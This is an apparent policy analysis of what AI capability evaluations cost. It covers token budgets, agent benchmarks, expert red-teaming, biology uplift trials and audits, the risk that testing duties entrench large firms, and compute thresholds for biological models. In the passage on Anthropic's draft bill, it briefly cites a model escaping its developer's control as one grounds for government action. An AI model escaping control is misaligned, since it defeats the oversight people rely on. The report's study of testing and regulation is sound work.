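The cost of testing also depends on how many tokens testers let the agent use. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, shows that a low token limit can lead testers to underestimate a model. About 8% of the institute's short cybersecurity tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the tasks the best models could usually complete from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14.

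At an input price of $3 per million tokens, an attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs about $150, or about $15 if nearly all the text comes from the cache. Eight such attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost between $12,000 and $120,000. AISI found that newer models gain more from large budgets than older models do. A weak model might therefore need only a moderate budget, but the developer can be sure only by raising the budget until the score levels off.

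Most published agent scores come from a single attempt at each task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) covers 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard and finds that many combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark are missing because the tests are expensive. Results from a single attempt can be very misleading. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which success can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent must succeed eight times in a row.

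With eight attempts per task, the $40,000 leaderboard would cost about $320,000. Eight is a common choice, but neither the EU AI Act nor the state laws prescribe a number. A customer-service agent has to succeed every time, so testers repeat a task to check its reliability. Safety testers repeat a task to learn how often a model that usually fails will succeed, because a criminal with plenty of attempts may need only one success.

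### Tests in which the model does machine-learning research

Some developers test whether their models can do AI research, because such models would speed up the development of more capable ones. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers without seeing the original code. Each attempt lasted up to 12 hours. With OpenAI's o1 model, the tokens cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20.

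Grading added $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all 20, because a second model checked each attempt against a detailed list of requirements. Hugging Face includes GPU rental for each attempt and puts the total at about $9,500. Running the test eight times brings the cost for one agent to more than $75,000.

Using o1 as the marker instead of a cheaper model would have raised the cost of marking from $66 to $830 per paper and accuracy from 83% to 84%. Human experts needed tens of hours to mark each paper. Starace and colleagues also spent several weeks with an original author of each paper to write the marking requirements, work that later users do not have to repeat.

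In other research tests, the rules fix most of the cost in advance. MLE-bench gives an agent 24 hours on a GPU for each of 75 data-science competitions. The full 1,800 GPU-hours would cost $2,700 at Hugging Face's prices, not counting the cost of running the model itself. A small model is cheaper to run, but it uses as much GPU time if it works to the limit. Many of the models in PaperBench stopped early, which would lower the bill for a weak agent.

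Hugging Face finds no general way to compress these tests. Starace and colleagues offer a version of PaperBench that costs about $4,200 and checks the agent's code without running it. Its scores correlate only weakly (0.48) with those of the full test, so they give a rough first indication of the full result.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teaming (adversarial testing) for biological or cyber risks requires specialists, and their time is the main cost. Testing a small model takes them about as long as testing a large one, unless the small model is so weak that they can stop early.

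Red-teaming reports give little basis for estimating a price. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that many exercises take place in private and produce only a few lines in a company's release documents. There seems to be no published price for a full expert exercise. If ten specialists each worked for two weeks at $148 an hour, a market rate for cybersecurity consultants, their time would cost about $118,000. The team size and duration are assumptions, and a real exercise could be several times smaller or larger.

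Vaccaro and colleagues also criticise the exercises this money pays for. A typical one ends once the model produces harmful content. It rarely includes a comparison group that uses ordinary web searches, so it can't show how much the model adds to what people could already do.

### Human uplift studies

An uplift study includes that comparison group and is by far the most expensive test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models. Participants used harmless stand-ins to attempt five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

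The trial lasted eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours of paid time in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000. The trial required a laboratory equipped for moderately hazardous organisms, with separate rooms for the two groups. The researchers also needed ethics approval, an independent statistician and two couriers to carry samples to assessors who didn't know which group had produced them.

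METR, one of whose researchers helped run the trial, puts the total cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Use of the language models accounted for less than 0.5% of that cost. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens, so the 77 people with access to the models used at most about 108 million, which would have cost about $8,000 even at $75 per million, the price of output from Claude Opus 4.1. A developer with a small model would therefore save almost nothing on such a trial.

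Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the main sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed, and the low success rate left the trial with only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group, for a one-sided test at the 5% level with a 95% chance of detecting the effect, is:

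n = 10.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The cost of an uplift study depends heavily on how small an increase in danger a regulator wants to detect. If the success rate without the model is 6.6%, about 44 people per group are enough to detect a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues suggest as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern. Detecting a doubling takes about 440 per group. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, the larger trial would cost about $11 million. The true figure would be lower, since many costs are fixed.

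Earlier studies were cheaper because they were smaller or didn't use a laboratory. Vaccaro and colleagues list one with 100 participants in four groups who researched how to create a biological threat, and another with 24 participants in groups of eight. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which staff with no laboratory experience had to get bacteria to produce a small protein. Even this modest task required laboratory space and a mass spectrometer to check the results.

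METR says that most of a trial's costs are fixed and that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place. This is true of a trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, whose participants could switch freely between models from three companies, but such a trial measures the combined effect of all the models. If a rule required a separate result for each model, the trial would need a separate group of participants for each, and participants account for much of the expense.

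Four new frontier models came out during the trial, so a developer could hardly wait for a trial before each release. METR proposes shared trials about twice a year, with cheaper tests of individual models in between. This suits companies that can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which developers of open-weight models can't do.

Some cost sharing already happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, funded the trial jointly with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. A small developer would not have to pay $1.9 million itself if it could rely on the results of such trials for models of similar ability.

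### Audits and compliance staff

Prices for audits of AI developers are as scarce as prices for red-teaming. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 do not yet seem to have a published price. Because they check compliance, their cost will depend more on a firm's procedures and records than on the size of its model. An audit that repeated the capability evaluations would add the cost of those tests.

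The existing estimates of staff time are weak evidence. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) discusses a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of the largest models to report to the government every quarter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which proposed the rule, estimated that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total for "between zero and 15 companies". Rinehart divides by 15 to get 333 hours per company, but if the rule had covered only five companies, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

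Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year. Their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140. He presents them as a check on official figures, which he suspects are too low, as trade associations said of the figures for the federal rule. But nobody compared the chatbots' answers with the records of a company that had done the work. At $56.40 an hour, the blended wage in a Californian cost study that Rinehart uses, 280 hours come to about $16,000. At the $148 consultants' rate, 1,140 hours come to about $169,000. These figures cover only reporting, not testing.

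People who can run the evaluations well are probably scarcer than money. METR says that a shortage of talent, especially skilled operations staff, is a bigger obstacle to uplift trials than funding. Automated tests also need specialists to choose the scaffold, check the logs for errors and decide whether a poor score reflects the model or the test. Employing one engineer, at an assumed total of $200,000 a year, costs more than most of the automated tests described here. A large developer already employs such people, but the seven-person startup Appenzeller describes would have to hire one or take someone off its product.

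### A worked comparison with training costs

Running the leaderboard's nine agent benchmarks and PaperBench on one model would cost a developer about $13,900 at the average price, with about $4,400 for the agent benchmarks and about $9,500 for PaperBench. Running them all eight times would cost about $112,000. The table compares these amounts with the rental cost of the training compute and includes a column for a developer that also pays for a $1.9 million uplift trial.

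| Training compute | Rental cost | Tests run once | Tests run eight times | Eight times, plus an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | $0.17 million | 8% | 64% | About 12 times the training cost |
| 10^25 FLOP | $17 million | 0.08% | 0.6% | 12% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $174 million | 0.008% | 0.06% | 1.2% |

As a share of training cost, the same set of automated tests is a thousand times more expensive for a model trained with 10^23 FLOP than for one trained with 10^26. At the states' threshold, the tests cost less than the rounding in the estimate of training cost.

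The 64% figure is too high for most small models because it is based mainly on prices for much larger ones. By the rule of thumb for training compute, 10^23 FLOP is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training it, or about 1.4 × 10^10 FLOP for this model. Kapoor and colleagues' logs contain about 2.5 billion tokens, or 280 million for each of the nine models. Processing 280 million tokens would take less than three GPU-hours at the utilisation assumed for training, and cost about $7. Chips are far less efficient when they generate text, but even at a hundredth of that efficiency the agent benchmarks would cost about $700.

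The cost of PaperBench falls less for a small model. The developer would still pay $1,320 for marking and about $360 for the agent's own GPUs. Running the model on a rented H100 for 12 hours per paper would add $600. The whole set would cost about $3,000, or $24,000 with eight repetitions, which is 14% of the cost of the training compute. More than half of that would go on marking and the agent's GPUs, which cost the same whatever the model's size.

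A small developer may also need fewer tests. A model of this size has little chance of reproducing machine-learning papers, so the developer could drop PaperBench if a few short tasks confirmed this. Most of the leaderboard's benchmarks, such as the one for airline customer service, are not directly related to serious harm. Their costs are a guide to the cost of agent tests, but a safety evaluation would replace many of them with tests of cyber or biological skills, which could cost much more or less.

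Startups that fine-tune large open models are in a worse position. The startup in the earlier example spent only about $700,000 on compute, but its finished model is as expensive to run as the large model it adapted. Eight repetitions at the average price would cost 16% of its compute spending, and possibly more because its model is large. Relying on the original developer's tests would save money, but those tests would miss any ability the fine-tuning added.

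All these percentages exclude the cost of specialist staff, red-teaming and audits. They are also relative to the compute for the final training run alone, so testing would be a smaller share of the total budget for a developer that spent heavily on earlier experiments.

In *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on testing the newest models, Cottier (2025) estimates that thorough and timely evaluation costs "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". He gives no breakdown, but the figure is plausible for a frontier developer that tests several models a year, pays specialists and contributes to an uplift trial. It would be a poor guide to the cost of testing one small model with existing question sets and a few agent tasks.

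Cottier also finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. A small developer whose model matches last year's best could therefore run last year's automated tests for a fraction of their original cost. The price of experts and laboratory space will not fall in the same way, so people are likely to make up a growing share of testing costs.

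## Whether testing every developer would entrench large companies

A universal testing duty would require every developer to run capability evaluations, whatever the size of its model. The expert time and laboratory space for these evaluations cost a startup about as much as they cost Google, which has far more revenue to cover them. The duty could therefore entrench large established firms by protecting them from new competitors. How much this matters depends on the size of the cost and on how customers and small firms react to it.

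### How a fixed cost favours the larger firm

The extra cost that a testing duty adds to each sale is:

compliance cost per unit = fixed compliance cost / units sold

Suppose testing costs every developer $300,000 a year, roughly the price of one engineer and a set of automated tests run eight times. A small company sells 10,000 yearly subscriptions at $200 each, and a large one sells 5 million at the same price. Testing adds $30 to the cost of each subscription for the small company and 6 cents for the large one. If the small company's customers can easily switch, it can't raise its price by $30 and has to absorb the cost. If it used to make $60 on each subscription, it loses half its profit.

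A new company would have to pay $300,000 for testing before it had any customers. At $60 a subscription, it would need 5,000 subscribers to cover the tests alone, and some founders would decide not to start. Others might sell to a larger firm. A buyer that already has a testing team could offer the same product without spending most of that money, so the company would be worth more to the buyer than to its founders.

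University groups and volunteers who give their models away have no sales to spread the cost of testing over, so their easiest way to comply would be to stop releasing models.

The effect is much smaller if testing is cheap. A developer that could comply by running an existing question set for $3,000 would add only 30 cents to each subscription. The effect also shrinks if the government pays for the tests, or if a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model can rely on the original developer's results. A small company can pass some of the cost on to customers if it sells something its large rivals don't offer. Where developers already spend $174 million on a training run, testing adds too little to determine who enters the market. The risk of entrenchment is greatest among developers far below the compute thresholds, who are now exempt.

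### Evidence from privacy and audit rules

No country has required every AI developer to test its models, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful comparison because it covers small companies as well as large ones. Regulators began enforcing it on May 25, 2018, and it made handling personal data more expensive and legally riskier.

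Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for purposes such as advertising, audience measurement and content hosting. One week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, the average number of vendors per site had fallen from 14.4 to 12.4 for visitors from the EU. Websites dropped about a quarter of their advertising vendors. The only type of vendor they used more was privacy compliance services.

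Websites were relatively more likely to keep the largest vendors. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports a 17% rise in vendor market concentration, measured with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. If three vendors serve 50, 30 and 20 websites, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the smallest then loses half its sites, the index rises 14%, to about 4,320, although neither of the larger vendors has gained a customer. The 17% rise could therefore have occurred even if large vendors also lost business, as long as small ones lost proportionally more.

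Most of the increase came from vendors that use personal data and from the growing relative shares of vendors owned by Facebook and Google. Johnson and colleagues also found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. They lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators watched most closely.

The study supports the entrenchment argument more strongly in the short run than later. Some websites probably dropped vendors out of caution and took them back when the expected fines did not arrive. Even so, an AI startup might not survive a few months of lost sales. The effect persisted in advertising, which suggests that the effect of a testing duty would last longer if regulators enforced it strictly. The study counts websites rather than revenue, so it doesn't show how much money moved to the larger vendors.

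American accounting rules offer evidence about the cost to small firms. Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess the internal controls behind their accounts and have an auditor check the assessment. Regulators let companies delay compliance if their public float, the value of shares held by outside investors, was below $75 million. Foreign companies below $700 million could delay the auditor's check.

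*The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) uses these lines as a natural experiment. Companies on either side of a line are much alike, so differences between them can reasonably be attributed to the rule. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more conservatively, but the rule also imposed real costs and, on balance, lowered the market value of small firms. *SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* uses the same $75 million line and finds that companies subject to the rule produced significantly fewer patents, and that other patents cited theirs less. The decline was larger at companies that were short of money or at high risk of lawsuits. Many AI startups are also short of money, but patents are a poor measure of innovation in a field that publishes much of its work openly.

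A fall in market value shows that investors thought the rule cost small firms more than it was worth to them, but not that larger rivals took their customers. Market value also leaves out benefits to people who own no shares, and Dharmapala (2016), in *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Sarbox Section 404(B)*, notes that the Act's effect on social welfare remains controversial. This omission would matter even more for AI, because testing for dangerous capabilities mainly protects people who have no connection with the developer.

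### What an exemption does near the line

Exempting small developers avoids most of the cost of testing. Suppose 1,000 small developers supply 5% of all AI use and five large ones supply the rest. If testing costs $300,000 a year per developer, testing everyone costs about $300 million a year, and testing only the five large developers costs $1.5 million. The exemption removes 99.5% of the cost and leaves 5% of use untested.

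That trade-off is good if harm is proportional to use, but it may be bad if a small model can cause great harm. A terrorist group needs only one copy of an open-weight model, and one copy adds almost nothing to the model's share of use.

An exemption also changes how firms behave. Louis Kaplow, an economist and legal scholar at Harvard, models this in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (2019). Firms in his model differ in productivity, which the regulator cannot observe, and their output causes some harm when regulated and more when exempt. The exemption spares small producers the cost of compliance, but it also shifts production towards them and gives firms just above the threshold a reason to shrink.

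Suppose a company could make $2 million a year with a model above the threshold, before paying for tests, or $1.8 million with an exempt model just below it. If testing costs $300,000 a year, the larger model would leave it with $1.7 million, so it builds the smaller one and earns $100,000 more. Leaving customers' interests aside, the exemption benefits society unless the untested smaller model is expected to cause over $100,000 a year more harm than the tested larger one would have.

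Kaplow also shows that the incentive to shrink below a threshold can be too weak. A tested model can still do harm that its developer's profits don't reflect, so the developer may stay above the threshold even when a smaller operation would be better for everyone else. A cluster of firms just under a threshold therefore does not prove that the threshold is badly placed.

The best-known example of firms clustering just below a threshold is in France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The firm must set up a works council and a safety committee, for example. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found more than twice as many manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50. Some may have under-reported their headcount, but many seem to have stopped hiring.

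Garicano and colleagues fitted an economic model to the distribution of firm sizes and estimated that the French laws cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated a welfare loss of 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust as slowly as they do in France, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely, though these totals depend heavily on the model. Small firms were the main winners and workers the main losers, with large firms losing somewhat less. Such a threshold therefore gives small firms an advantage over larger competitors, even though it discourages the best small firms from growing.

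Some companies near the Sarbanes–Oxley line also kept their public float below $75 million by investing less, paying out more cash to shareholders and reporting lower earnings than comparable firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) adds that a company below the line has a reason to borrow instead of issuing shares, because new shares raise its public float and debt does not.

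Compute is easier to adjust than headcount. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could cut it to just under 10^25, avoiding the EU's testing duty and saving about $3.5 million in rented chips. The model would be only slightly worse, since error falls slowly as compute grows. A French firm that stays at 49 employees to avoid the rules that start at 50 gives up more. Developers could therefore plausibly cluster just below the EU threshold, especially startups selling in Europe.

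American startups have less reason to stay below 10^26 FLOP because those with revenue under $500 million have few obligations when they cross the state threshold. Large laboratories can't stay below it and still compete at the frontier. If lawmakers required expensive tests above the threshold, more startups would have a reason to stay below it, and the developers just under it would be among the most capable ones exempt from testing.

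### The charge that large laboratories write the rules

Critics of AI safety laws suspect that large laboratories support testing because they can afford it and their rivals can't. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can absorb delays and keep an assessor on retainer, while a laboratory with 12 engineers and a better training method cannot. It also reports that Vice President JD Vance said in September 2026 that he was uneasy about frontier companies being the ones to ask for rules. Andreessen Horowitz objects to compute thresholds partly for a similar reason, that small developers have small legal teams.

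Large AI companies are lobbying Congress. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes a further jump in the industry's spending in the third quarter.

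Amuse on X also relays Washington Examiner reports that OpenAI's lobbyists were backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026. That account is second-hand, but CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* confirms the main point, that a top OpenAI executive publicly endorsed mandatory outside safety reviews.

Defenders reply that these proposals bind large laboratories and exempt small ones. Anthropic (2026), for example, limits the duties in its *Advanced AI Framework* to developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A startup that trained a very large model would be exempt until it met one of the financial criteria. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heaviest duties for very large developers,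 roughly five companies according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

The debate over California's SB 53 is also some evidence against the idea that safety laws favor the industry. Anthropic supported the bill, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Large technology companies belong to several of these groups, and they would have had a reason to welcome the law if they had expected it to shut out competitors.

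On this evidence, the laws and bills now under discussion would do little to entrench large companies. A developer just above Anthropic's financial criteria would be at some disadvantage. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01% from one with $50 billion, though it would not put either out of business. The concern about entrenchment is much stronger for a requirement to test every developer's models, which none of these proposals contains.

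Capture can also mean that a company gets weak rules for itself. Critics accused Anthropic of this when Politico revealed on October 16, 2026 that the company had been circulating a draft federal bill among members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would require covered developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

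Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* says that only the Commerce Department could ask for a suspension, and only from a federal judge in Washington, D.C. The article also notes that the bill would regulate Anthropic, which drafted it.

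Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, says Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. He thinks the company put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns. The blogger thezvi makes a similar accusation in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, but also quotes the legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who considers the bill fairly reasonable. Bullock thinks there may be a good reason to limit emergency powers if one doesn't trust the president to use them fairly against a company he dislikes.

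*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) reproduces a reply to critics of the draft bill from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino says the threshold for harm comes from California law and that the company wants to override state law only narrowly. He promises clearer wording to preserve the states' role in setting standards for independent evaluators. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports that the company will revise the draft.

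At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), a broader outline for legislation that calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, and limits on the pace of development. Some of these measures would slow Anthropic itself. The company has delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, according to *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside the company.

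The draft bill gives startups little reason to fear that Anthropic is trying to regulate them out of business. It is less reassuring about startups' safety record. If a weak federal law replaced stronger state laws, states could do less about large developers now and perhaps about small ones later, depending on how much state law it displaced.

People disagree about how much companies should shape such laws. In Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies should be regulated but should not write the regulations. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security replies that governments lack the expertise to regulate without the companies, which know most about new capabilities and how well the tests work. Both points are persuasive, and they are compatible. Legislators can ask a laboratory which tests work without asking it to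 draft the clause that sets out when the government may stop its model.

### Too few assessors

Even a law that treats every developer the same can favour large ones if there aren't enough qualified people to do the testing. Anthropic's framework would require each covered developer to hire at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law's passage, though Anthropic acknowledges that a mature field of such evaluators does not yet exist. California legislators were more cautious in an earlier version of SB 53, which put off audits until 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

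Suppose ten accredited assessors can each complete six assessments a year, or 60 in total. That would be enough for the 40 models that Kumar and Manning expect to pass 10^25 FLOP in 2027. If a universal duty covered 1,000 models a year, the same assessors would need nearly 17 years to assess one year's releases. Prices would rise, and large companies could book assessors in advance or pay more to go first, while startups would have to keep paying their staff as they waited for approval.

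Amuse on X considers this the main way the FRONTIER Act could hurt new companies, even though the smaller ones don't need the licensed assessors. The bill would have the Commerce Department license assessors and the Government Accountability Office review the market every year. Amuse replies that a report on a concentrated market comes too late. It wants assessors to publish their waiting times and explain in writing why they reject a model, and developers to be able to take their test results from one assessor to another.

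Large companies alone may also use up the supply of testers. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators with employee-like access would make some of the most skilled testers unavailable for outside work. METR already finds that skilled staff are harder to find than money for uplift trials. An exempt startup that still wanted an independent test could then struggle to get one.

Anthropic's framework also warns of "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the least demanding assessor. It suggests that the government rate assessors and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, at least in high-stakes cases. Random assignment would also make it harder for a large company to keep the best assessors for itself. The framework also suggests pooling funds from the whole industry, which could help small developers if they were allowed to draw on the pool.

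All these difficulties grow with the number of developers covered, which is a strong argument for phasing in any broad testing duty and for letting small developers meet it with standard automated tests that don't require an accredited assessor.

### Testing by contract

A small developer exempt from a testing law may still have to test its models because a customer insists. A bank or hospital that buys AI tools may worry about lawsuits or its own regulators. If its large suppliers publish test results, it may ask a startup for the same. Baker Botts advises companies that depend on advanced AI to discuss safety testing, incident reporting and security with their vendors, and expects these subjects to shape future contracts.

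This is a law firm's forecast, and it is too early to know how common such demands will become. But the GDPR evidence makes it more credible, because websites' own choices of vendors made the vendor market more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues suggest that larger vendors have more resources for compliance and that customers may also prefer them because their products are better. A hospital could easily reason the same way about AI suppliers.

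Testing requirements in contracts could be worse for a startup than a law, because a law sets one standard, while each large customer may send its own questionnaire and ask for different tests. Each customer's requirements add a fixed cost that the startup can spread only over its sales to that customer. A startup might reasonably turn down a $50,000 contract that required $24,000 of tests. The compute exemption would not help, since it removes only the legal duty to test.

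### Whether testing could help unknown firms

Independent testing could also help small firms. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained that buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones offer a price that suits the average car, so owners of good cars leave the market. Similarly, customers who can't judge an unknown company's model may choose a famous company's model instead. A credible test result would give the unknown company evidence to show them, which a well-known company needs less.

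There is little direct evidence that testing helps small AI developers win trust. Amodei argues that customers, like job candidates, sometimes reward companies for responsible practices, which pushes competitors to copy them. His examples come from one of the best-known laboratories, so they are weak evidence about an obscure one. Iliev's results are discouraging because audits are meant to win investors' trust, yet the market value of small firms fell. The loss might have been smaller for companies that chose to have their controls audited because they expected to benefit.

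This suggests keeping testing voluntary for small developers, and making the tests cheap and widely recognised so that those who need customers' trust can earn it. A universal duty would have one advantage, since customers would know that every supplier had passed some minimum standard. But testing whether a model can help make a weapon doesn't show whether it reads X-rays correctly, which is what a hospital needs to know. The commercial benefit would come mostly from tests of accuracy and reliability, which the safety laws don't require.

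A small developer may find it easier than a large one to make its case to a buyer who cares about misuse. SecureBio argues that low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A startup with a weak model could therefore make its case with just a question set and some skilled work, while a frontier laboratory whose model scores well has to show that its safeguards hold.

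## Specialised biological models below the threshold

Heim and Koessler's claim that models below the threshold are very unlikely to be dangerous applies to general-purpose models. Critics of the exemption usually point to biological models, which developers train mostly on DNA, RNA or protein data. Scientists write a protein's chain of amino acids as a string of letters, so a model can learn to guess a missing amino acid in the same way a chatbot learns to guess a missing word. A trained model can predict the shape a protein will fold into, estimate the effect of a mutation or propose a new protein. Researchers use such models to develop drugs and vaccines, but the same abilities might help someone make a pathogen more harmful.

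According to Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, chatbots could help more people attempt a biological attack, while biological models could make an attack far more devastating. An uplift study with novices, like the trial by Hong and colleagues, tests for the first risk but would reveal little about a tool used mostly by trained biologists.

### Why compute is a weaker guide in biology

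Epoch AI usually focuses on training compute, but gives it a minor place in its database of 1,196 AI models in biology, which covers releases since September 2024. It finds that progress in the field seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

Some kinds of biological data are scarce. The Protein Data Bank, the main collection of experimentally determined protein structures, held about 213,000 entries and was growing by 6.5% a year when Epoch AI compiled *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. Extra chips don't give a developer more measurements to train on, and a small model trained on the right measurements may outperform a large one that lacks them.

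Evo 2, a DNA model announced in February 2025 by a team led by the non-profit Arc Institute, was trained without data on viruses that can infect human cells. As a result, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the model was worse at predictions about human viruses. The omission hardly changed the training compute, so a FLOP count could not distinguish Evo 2 from a similar model trained without this precaution.

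Biological models are also small. Most of those in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and newer ones can do more with fewer parameters. EvolutionaryScale says in *ESM Cambrian* that its protein models with 6 billion parameters or fewer match and even exceed much larger models of the previous generation, though this is the company's claim about its own product.

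Larger models still perform better. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) reports training EvolutionaryScale's earlier protein model, ESM3, at 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Error fell as training compute rose, and the largest version improved most with extra training in following instructions. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question how well compute tracks capability and risk in this field. On this evidence, compute can rank models that share a design and a dataset, but it is of little use for comparing models trained on different data.

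General-purpose models can also operate specialised biological tools. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) scores AI agents on computer-based design tasks relevant to biosecurity, first unaided and then with such tools. The pooled risk score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 with tools. Claude Fable 5 gained 0.47 and Claude Opus 5 only 0.004. Agents with lower unaided scores tended to gain more, apparently because the quality of the tools limits what any agent can achieve. The score does not measure whether anyone could carry out the designs in a laboratory, but the results suggest that a small exempt tool can determine what a very expensive model can do. A law that counts each model's compute separately need not lead anyone to test the two together.

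### ESM3 and Evo 2 against the thresholds

Hayes and colleagues report that the largest ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. For Evo 2, *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* gives 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion base pairs, the single letters of DNA. If each letter counts as one token, the earlier rule of thumb gives:

6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

*C3P* (2026), a paper on models of bacterial genes, applies the same formula to DNA models, but the Evo 2 total here is an estimate.

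The smallest ESM3 model, which anyone can download, took far less compute to train. With its 1.4 billion parameters, a single pass over all 771 billion tokens in the dataset would need about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and Hayes and colleagues say their smaller models used only part of the data. The table also includes xTrimoPGLM-100B, a Chinese protein model from 2023. The table's cost estimates use the same rental price as the earlier calculations.

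| Model | Training compute | Rental cost | Share of EU threshold (10^25) | Share of state threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 1.4 billion parameters (open) | At most about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP | $11,000 | 0.07% | 0.007% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | $1 million | 6% | 0.6% |
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | $1.9 million | 11% | 1.1% |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | About 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP | $3.9 million | 22% | 2.2% |

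Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars, several times the price assumed here. Models trained with this much compute are among the most expensive in biology. The lowest compute total that developers reported in Epoch AI's database was 10^17 FLOP, which one H100 at 40% utilisation could perform in about four minutes.

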